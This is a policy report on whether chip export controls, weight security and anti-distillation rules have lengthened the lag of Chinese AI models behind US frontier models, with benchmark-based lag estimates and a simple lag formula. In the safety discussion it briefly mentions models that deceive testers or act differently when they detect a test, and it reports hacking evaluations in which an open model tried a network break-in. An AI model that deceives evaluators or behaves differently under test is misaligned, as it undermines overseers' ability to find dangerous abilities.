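# Have Chip Export Controls, Model-Weight Security and Anti-Distillation Rules Slowed AI Catch-Up?

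## Three ways to catch up and three policies against them

AI catch-up means that developers behind the leaders match what the leaders have already achieved. A handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI follow some months behind. Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep them from catching up, mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips. The American companies also guard their trained models against theft and forbid customers to train competing models on those models' answers.

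The frontier is the best AI capability that any developer has shown at a given date. A follower is a developer, or a country's best developer, that is behind the frontier. The follower's lag, or catch-up time, is the number of months it takes to reach a level of capability after a leader does. The leader's lead is the same interval. A lag can stay constant while the follower improves quickly, because the frontier moves too. So neither an impressive new Chinese model nor a late one proves whether the policies have worked.

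### How developers make a large model

A large AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by many connections. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that set the strength of those connections. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia is their best-known supplier.

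In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts. In post-training, the second stage, the developer trains the resulting base model further to make it good at particular tasks. The developer may show it worked examples from a specialist field, or reward it for correct answers, such as solutions to maths problems that a program can check. Post-training needs less compute than pretraining but a lot of human labour.

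Every answer the trained model gives also takes compute. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute than other models, both in training and in use.

A developer therefore needs chips from beginning to end. The weights exist as a file from pretraining onwards. Outsiders get the outputs, the text and code the model produces, only once the developer lets them use the model. Most leading American companies keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the outputs. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

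Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use, and less from model size. The shift to post-training can help a follower a great deal, because it can use another company's outputs at that stage. The shift to compute during use makes catching up harder, because a service that reasons at length for millions of customers needs a great many chips.

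### The routes and the policies

A follower can build its own models with its own compute, copy a leader's weights, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Each route has a policy aimed at it.

| Way to catch up | What the follower needs | Policy against it | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build its own models | Chips, owned or rented, with data and engineers | Chip controls | The US and allied governments, by law |
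| Copy a leader's weights | The file, and chips to run it | Weight security | Mainly the company that owns the weights |
| Train on a leader's outputs | Access to the leader's service, and chips for training | Anti-distillation rules and safeguards | The company, by contract and technical blocks, with some government help |

Chip controls are US and allied export rules on advanced AI chips, the computing power they supply and the tools used to make them. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), they are meant to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time to advance its own. The rules work through the people who sell, ship or host the chips, because American regulators have little power over a laboratory in Beijing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the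 chips could still rent time on them in someone else's data centre, have them diverted through a third country, or design its own chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the legal status of renting, which lawyers call "remote access", was unsettled for years. A US rule of November 2026 addresses all three routes, though its text covers only data centres outside the United States.

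Chip controls are harder to enforce than to draft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they assume someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep restricted customers off cloud services. When the paper appeared in April 2026, the controls themselves provided none of these abilities. The November rule partly fills this gap. Under it, chip sellers are expected to obtain records of a foreign data centre's checks on its own customers, but the reliability of those records depends on the data centre.

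Some of a follower's assets are beyond the reach of chip controls. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, which Chatham House takes as a main reason to doubt that chips are a lasting chokepoint. The argument has merit but is slightly overstated, since American developers can also use better algorithms and have far more chips to run them on. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) identifies a clearer limit on chip controls, which may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

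Copying the weights is by far the shortest route. A thief with the weights and enough chips can use the leader's model at once, without doing the pretraining or post-training, so the lag for that model falls to almost nothing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the possible loss at years of technological advantage. That is probably too high if the thief is a country whose own best developers trail by months, though it may be right for a country with no such developers. The thief also catches up with only one release, while the leader goes on to develop the next.

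Companies are largely responsible for protecting themselves against such theft, and they set their own standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard that Anthropic then applied to its more dangerous models. It was meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that used known techniques against many targets. It did not cover a state that targeted Anthropic specifically with new methods, and Anthropic expected to need a higher standard for that later. (Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.) Leaving out such attackers matters for the question of Chinese catch-up, but they are also hard to stop. *AI Security Priorities* counts defending weights against the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

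Governments have also tried to control weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a January 2025 US rule that required an export licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, and it was formally rescinded in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Even in force, the rule would have restricted companies that wanted to send their weights abroad, but it would not have stopped anyone from stealing them.

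Distillation differs from the other two ways to catch up because the follower uses only what the leader already sells. It is not illegal, and developers everywhere use it, often on their own models. The first barrier to it is contractual. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, published in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Contracts do little against customers who hide their identity. Eadicicco (2026), in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models*, reported that in April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of using tens of thousands of surrogate accounts for distillation. So the companies also rely on technical safeguards that detect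 and block suspicious use.

The government's role has been modest. In the same memorandum, the White House promised to share information with the companies, help them coordinate, develop good practice with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ANI's *US Flags Industrial-scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms*. By mid-October 2026, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, an article in the newsletter CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026). Exporters may not freely supply the foreign organisations on that list.

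A much blunter measure is to restrict foreign access to the models themselves. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used one returned only on 1 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites lawyers who called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. Reports linked the order to the models' hacking abilities, so distillation was apparently not the reason. A similar order would still cut off a distiller's supply of new outputs, but it would also cut off every legitimate customer abroad.

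A rule about outputs cannot take back the answers a follower has already collected. Such a rule also matters less than its advocates suppose if distillation explains only a small part of Chinese progress, which is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. Chan (2026), testifying to a US House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, wanted the distillation campaigns stopped but said that they do not fully explain what Chinese laboratories have achieved. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that it cannot directly advance the frontier, though it can spread capabilities faster.

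Published research and departing staff help a follower whichever route it takes, and none of the three policies does much about either. Woodward and Rogoyski recall the American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. They expect the movement of AI experts between countries to gradually weaken today's controls in a similar way. The comparison works well for papers and published weights but poorly for chips, because an ordinary computer could run encryption software but can't pretrain a leading model.

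The routes also affect one another. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers who are short of compute because a Chinese team can send an American model one expensive query and train on the answer as often as it likes. Tighter chip controls may thus push followers towards distillation, so measuring the effect of either policy alone can mislead.

### Longer lags, and whether they matter for safety

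Did any of these policies lengthen the lag, and if so, would the extra months matter for safety? A yes to the first question would not settle the second, and even the first is harder to answer than it looks. Chan holds that chip controls have slowed Chinese AI development in the near term, but also that Chinese laboratories have trailed closely behind the American ones. Both can be true if the lag would have been even shorter without the controls. In November 2026 unnamed sources partly blamed distillation safeguards for the late arrival of Z.AI's next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), but one late release is not enough to show that the lag has grown.

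Much of the testimony comes from parties with something to gain. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic has urged Washington to tighten export controls. Anthropic competes with the companies those controls would hold back. The Chinese embassy in Washington credits the country's progress to its "own dedication and effort" and to international cooperation.

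Many people who fear advanced AI want one developer to be well ahead so that it has time to fix safety problems. Suppose a developer finds that its newest model deceives its testers or helps amateurs break into computer networks. If a rival is only a few weeks behind, pausing for repairs could lose the developer its place, so it may be tempted to release the model anyway. A year's lead would give it time to stop, test and fix the model. Testing also takes longer than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. A lag also gives everyone else time to prepare before a dangerous ability appears in a model that anyone can download. In July 2026, British and American government testers set Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, to break into a simulated corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski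 report that it completed the break-in once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Sceptics reply that nothing obliges a leader to use its lead for safety. It may use the time to go faster or to entrench itself, and it may be wrong about the safety of its own system, with no strong competitor to expose the mistake. The pressure to hurry also comes from the nearest rival, which for OpenAI is more likely to be Anthropic or Google than anyone in China. Controls aimed at China do not widen one American company's lead over another. This seems the most serious doubt, because it would hold even if every policy worked perfectly. A national lead would give American companies room to slow down together, but only if they agreed to or their government made them. Chan wants the United States to keep its edge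 and also to work out common safety protocols with China, since criminals and third countries can use both countries' models.

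## How far behind the followers are

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the leaders in 2026 range from just over a month to eight months or more, and two testers can differ by almost half a year on the same model. Most of the disagreement comes from using different tests and different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

### Months and points

Analysts state the gap in points or in months. To get the gap in points, they subtract the follower's best score today from the leader's. To get it in months, they look up when a leader first reached the follower's best score.

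Gaps in scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) are easy to misread because they depend partly on how hard the questions are. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence had the best Chinese model 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, with 81.1 against 83.4. Earlier in the year they had measured a 15% gap. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the best Chinese model 47 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. Both the models and the test had changed between the two comparisons. On an easy test all the models score near the top, so the gap between their scores shrinks regardless of their abilities.

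Measuring the gap in months suits the question of catch-up better, but it shows only how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A follower that is five months behind today may need much longer than that to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calls the time still needed the forward-looking gap. Estimating it requires a forecast.

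Many of the careful estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. A plain average would penalise models that took harder tests, so Epoch fits one statistical model to all the results. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty (the capability an AI model needs to score 50%) and slope (how sharply scores rise around that point). It also gives each AI model the capability score that best predicts its results on the benchmarks it took. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

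Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60 in Epoch's table. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scores 159.35, just under 8 points higher. The first American model to score above 151.60 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it was released. Its lag then grew by a day every day and had passed six months by 28 May. Any average lag over time therefore depends on how often followers release models as well as on how good the models are.

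### Epoch's averages

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, according to Epoch AI. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch measured it for each day by finding the last date on which the best American score was no higher than that day's best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. Every model at the frontier in those years was American.

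Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of who built them. In October 2025 it estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 3.5 months on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and rounded this to three months in the headline. The gap in score was 7 points. This lag is shorter than the Chinese one, probably because Meta, an American company, published some of the strongest open models of 2024. Its Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model of the time, briefly closing the gap. By 2026 the best open models were nearly all Chinese, so the newer open-weight figures also serve as estimates of the Chinese lag.

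For January to May 2026, Epoch AI gives an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise by 8 points. The lag in months is shorter than that mostly because Epoch uses a lenient test for catching up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's own ECI score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

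The remaining few weeks of the discrepancy probably arise because the American record rises in jumps. Kimi K2.6's score lies between those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A smooth line through those two models would reach Kimi K2.6's score in late September 2025, but the calculation counts from November, when Gemini 3 Pro came out.

Six months is the fairer figure for how long followers take to reach the same level, and four is closer to the shortest lag compatible with the scores. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. GLM-5.1, which Z.AI released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, 0.06 points below GPT-5. Under a strict rule, it had failed to match an eight-month-old model. With the one-point tolerance that Epoch used for China, its lag falls to under five months. The scores also change when Epoch recalculates the index. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained almost two points between two editions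 of the table, equivalent to about seven weeks of American progress. The rise from three months in the October 2025 analysis to four in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the gap widened, especially because Epoch changed its method in between.

### Two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026 and presented it as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were less than three months old. This looks about right on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a tracker that uses the index, matched V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older, the smallest lag in the tracker up to June 2026. However, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, placed V4 Pro near GPT-5, which was eight months older, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in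 the AI race*. CAISI tested cybersecurity, software development, maths, natural science and abstract reasoning, and V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models only in maths.

DeepSeek has a product to promote, and The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda. But one of CAISI's later results agrees with a finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, CAISI (2026) judged the hacking ability of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI also picked Opus 4.6 as the closest match to GLM-5.2 on narrow hacking tasks.

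The choice of tests probably explains more than politics does. According to scaling01, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. Developers everywhere train hard for these useful skills. CAISI's broader tests include abilities that Chinese developers have apparently advertised less.

The measured lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the test questions. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached, usually at intervals of five percentage points. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Epoch AI likewise notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the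 public ones. This can happen without cheating, if a developer trains on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark or fails to remove copies of its questions from the training data.

Some of the difference may come from how the models are tested. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through an outside hosting company, where a faulty set-up can make them perform worse. Some "private" tests have also been less private for American companies. OpenAI, for instance, has had access to FrontierMath, a collection of hard maths problems. Still, bad hosting would have to be common and serious to explain a near doubling of the lag.

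Researchers have measured the lag in hacking more often than in most fields, and their results agree fairly well. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but only like the older Claude Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to break into. These results imply a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on this measure. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that the narrow set had 70 tests and that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on it. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months from 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

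However, a model can be only a short time behind the leaders and still be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, before those jumps, so CAISI rated it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Kimi K3 and the models after it

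Claims that China had caught up were most prominent in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Its evidence was one ranking by the evaluator Arena of how well models build the visible part of websites. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then the strongest American model on general release, on only 12 of 35 benchmarks. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry.

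The analyst scaling01 put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, where K3 had a preliminary score of about 155.5. K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath. British and American government testers tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

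The same pattern holds for all three Chinese models. The table gives each model's lag at release, in months. The broad tests are CAISI's for the first two models and the ECI for Kimi K3. The hacking figures are based on AISI's matches.

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Broad tests | Hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 | about 8 | 5 to 8.5 (narrow tasks) |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 | about 6 | 4 to 7 |
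| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 | no figure in months |

Figures from the autumn don't show a smaller gap. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from the research non-profit METR on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. In October the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag was also about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

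A tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka gives much shorter lags. Raschka compared release dates using one early version of the Artificial Analysis index throughout, because the company keeps changing it. Kimi K3 came out 95 days after an American model with an equal score, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out 64 days after one, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a second-hand account in Japanese. By 3 December, with no better open model out, the lag had grown from 64 days to 93. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the lag might grow to nine months, but it gave no method. It also mistook Epoch's hacking result for a general gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

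Few of these numbers seem to come up in public debate. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests consistently put Chinese models months behind, while commentators keep describing China as about to catch up.

### The lag since the first chip controls

The United States introduced its first broad chip controls on China in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. Epoch's data begin in January 2023, so they can't be used to compare the lag before and after the first rule. When the second rule came, GPT-4 was seven months old and no Chinese model had matched it. None passed it until May 2024, which accounts for the 14-month maximum lag. The lag grew after the second rule, but it had been growing since GPT-4 came out.

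The lag then shrank quickly. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, its first widely noticed reasoning model, 130 days after an American model with the same score on Raschka's scale. The lag was longer on harder tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that on *WeirdML*, a set of unusual programming problems, no open model had matched OpenAI's first full reasoning model 11 months after its preview version appeared. On the ECI, the lag grew again during 2025, and by mid-December no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier.

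Sources disagree about how the gap is changing in 2026. CAISI says it is widening. The Decoder counters with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap has held fairly steady, and AISI's hacking tests show it narrowing. The best reading is that the lag was long in 2023 and early 2024, fell sharply by early 2025, and has since ranged from roughly four to nine months on broad tests, with no trend that the measures agree on. The lag did not change obviously at either rule date. That alone is little evidence about the rules' effect, since nobody observed the lag China would have had without them.

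### What a matched score leaves out

All these comparisons depend on what companies choose to release. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April for a limited group, and the related Fable 5 reached general users only in June. A lag measured from public release therefore leaves out months when the leader already had the capability. From the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April announcement, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Such extrapolations can easily be wrong, but the estimate is twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3. Chinese companies may also hold models back, which would make them look further behind than they are. Z.AI, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. Overall,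 release timing has probably made the followers look closer than they are so far.

Models with equal scores can also differ in usefulness. Mozilla's 4.4-month gap is between models that both run in someone else's data centre. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up Mozilla lists for serving the model has at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Older data on customers' spending also suggest a difference in usefulness. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, closed models earned 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025.

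For some purposes, however, a model several months behind is good enough. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of CAISI's seven tests, and by August 2026 eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter were open-weight. A criminal who needs a model with a certain level of hacking skill also gains nothing from one that far exceeds it. The lag measures how many months pass before that level becomes widely available, but price and hardware determine how many people can then use it.

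### The gaps between American companies

The leading American companies are much closer to one another than to their Chinese followers. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the leader on the ECI changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In Epoch AI's table, Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models 23 days later. Google regained the lead with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and lost it to GPT-5.4 Pro after 14 days. The margins were often tiny. On 5 February OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored within a point of each other, well within the index's uncertainty.

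Some American companies also trail the leader. Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, was two months behind on the same table, and by July scaling01 placed Google behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's seven-month average for China is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one, and few companies have the best American model for long.

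## How to tell whether a policy changed the lag

A policy's effect on the lag is the difference between the actual lag and the lag that would have occurred without the policy. Nobody can observe the second one, which economists call the counterfactual. Anyone who claims that chip controls worked or failed is guessing what that lag would have been, and most people don't state their guess.

Miller (2025), in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, asks what China would have had without the controls on chipmaking tools. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received at least one of the most advanced machines in 2019 and probably many more after that. He doesn't ask the same question about the controls on the chips themselves. Instead, he compares Chinese models with American ones, finds them fairly evenly matched on benchmarks and concludes that the controls have not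 seriously slowed Chinese models. The right comparison is with the models China would have built if it could buy any chip it wanted. Chinese models could be seven months behind American ones, and the controls could have caused most of that lag or none of it.

### Obstacles to a fair comparison

The US rules cover all of China, so there is no comparison group of Chinese developers with the same engineers and money but free access to chips. Trailing American companies such as Meta face no chip controls, but they also differ from Chinese developers in funding, staff and customers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) instead compares projects related to language models with all other projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, counting how often programmers copied them in the weeks around four US measures. This removes changes that affected the whole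 site. However, the number of copies reflects programmers' interest in a project and doesn't show how late a Chinese model was.

The date of a rule is also a poor guide to when it began to constrain companies. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia designed a chip for China, the H800, that complied with the rules but matched the performance of the restricted H100. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s. Measuring the effect from October 2022 would therefore include a year in which Chinese companies could legally stock up. Stockpiling can even shorten the lag temporarily if companies buy chips earlier than they otherwise would have.

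Chips bought before a ban keep working after it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so after three years a dollar buys about 3.3 times as much. By then the old chips are poor value, but they can still train models. A ban on new chips therefore mostly takes effect gradually, because the leader keeps adding chips and the follower can't.

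Differences in funding can also affect the lag. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Some of that gap would exist without chip controls, because the leading American companies have more to spend. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the chip bans. But he runs High-Flyer, which CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes as China's top-ranked hedge fund in 2019, and few Chinese start-ups have that kind of backing. The effects of funding and chip controls are hard to separate, because investors have less reason to fund a company that can't buy chips.

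A comparison of the years before and after October 2022 captures the effects of both the first broad chip controls and ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched that November. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes the two events as dual shocks to Chinese developers. The controls made chips harder to get, and ChatGPT's launch led Chinese laboratories to rush to build language models.

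The policies also overlap. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models an actor that obtains a capability by whichever route succeeds first. Suppose there are two independent routes, each with a constant chance of success that implies an average wait of two years. With both open, the average wait is one year. Closing either route alone adds a year, but closing both means the actor never obtains the capability. The effect of closing one route therefore depends on whether the other is open.

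Finally, the lag in months also changes when the frontier speeds up or slows down. The frontier has advanced 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models. For models without reasoning, the rate was only 6, according to Epoch AI. A follower seven points behind trails by 14 months at the slower rate and six months at the faster one. This may explain some of the fall in China's measured lag after 2024.

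Progress also comes in bursts. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a breakthrough, and the others then work out how it was done and close the gap. A rule will therefore look like a success if it takes effect just before a jump and like a failure if it takes effect just after. The United States tightened its chip rules in December 2024, three months after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared. DeepSeek released R1 the next month, which would have made the controls look ineffective whether or not they were working.

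### A simple model of the lag

A rough calculation can at least show how large an effect to expect. The formula below and the figures calculated from it are original to this report, not taken from a published study.

The calculation uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better training methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, it doubles effective compute. Suppose that:

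- the follower always has 1/R of the leader's compute;
- both sides' compute grows by a factor of e^c a year;
- methods improve by a factor of e^a a year;
- the follower gets each new method d years after the leader.

On a logarithmic scale, and leaving out a shared constant, the leader's effective compute at time t is (c + a)t. The follower's is ct − ln R + a(t − d), where ln is the natural logarithm. If capability depends only on effective compute, the lag L is how far back the leader was where the follower is now:

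(c + a)(t − L) = ct − ln R + a(t − d)

Solving for L gives:

**L = (ln R + a·d) / (c + a)**

If compute grows 5x a year and methods improve 3x a year, c is 1.61 and a is 1.10. If methods spread at once (d = 0), a follower with half the leader's compute is about 3 months behind, one with a fifth is about 7 months behind, and one with a tenth is about 10. If methods instead take half a year to reach the follower, one with a fifth of the leader's compute is about 9.6 months behind.

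Because R enters as a logarithm, each halving of the follower's compute adds only about three months, however much it had to start with. This makes it possible to separate the effect of policy from that of a limited budget. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but could have afforded a fifth without export controls. The controls then account for about 3 of the 10 months added by its compute shortfall.

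If distillation, or training on a leader's outputs, multiplies a follower's effective compute by k, it shortens the lag by ln k/(c + a), or about 5 months for k = 3. The choice of k = 3 is only an illustration, though Epoch AI weakly favours a several-fold gain.

The lag widens if the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's. If the leader's compute grows 5x a year and the follower's grows 3x, the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's newest level, grows by about 2.8 months each year. The backward-looking lag, which most trackers report, grows by about 2.3 months each year.

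Even if the follower's compute stopped growing, its backward-looking lag would grow by only about 7 months in the first year. So a successful rule should make the lag bend upwards over a year or two. Someone who expects a sudden jump at the date of the rule will probably conclude, wrongly, that the rule had no effect.

### How fast compute and methods are growing

The figure for compute is fairly reliable. In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI still estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x.

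Training compute may not keep growing at its current rate. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's total, which can continue only until they hold a large share of it. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5x a year for everyone, the lag of a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would rise from 7 months to 9.6 without any change in policy.

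The rate of progress in methods is much less certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from 3x to 60x a year. The 3x figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly 3x to 4x, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models and found that methods shared across the field reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or 3x to 4x a year.

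Higher estimates include more of post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, but says that the guess could easily change. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked for the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. It found progress of 16x to 60x a year, depending on how it averaged the results, and expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

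The newest estimate is lower, at 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gets this figure by pooling four estimates. The pooled figure relies mainly on the compute needed to run a model at a given level of capability, so it does not refute the higher figures for training.

The table shows the lag in months for three rates of progress in methods, with compute growing at 5x throughout. Methods spread immediately in every column except the one with a delay.

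| Progress in methods | R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 10 | R = 5, half-year delay | Months saved by distillation worth 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 3.1 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 10x a year | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| 20x a year | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 2.9 |

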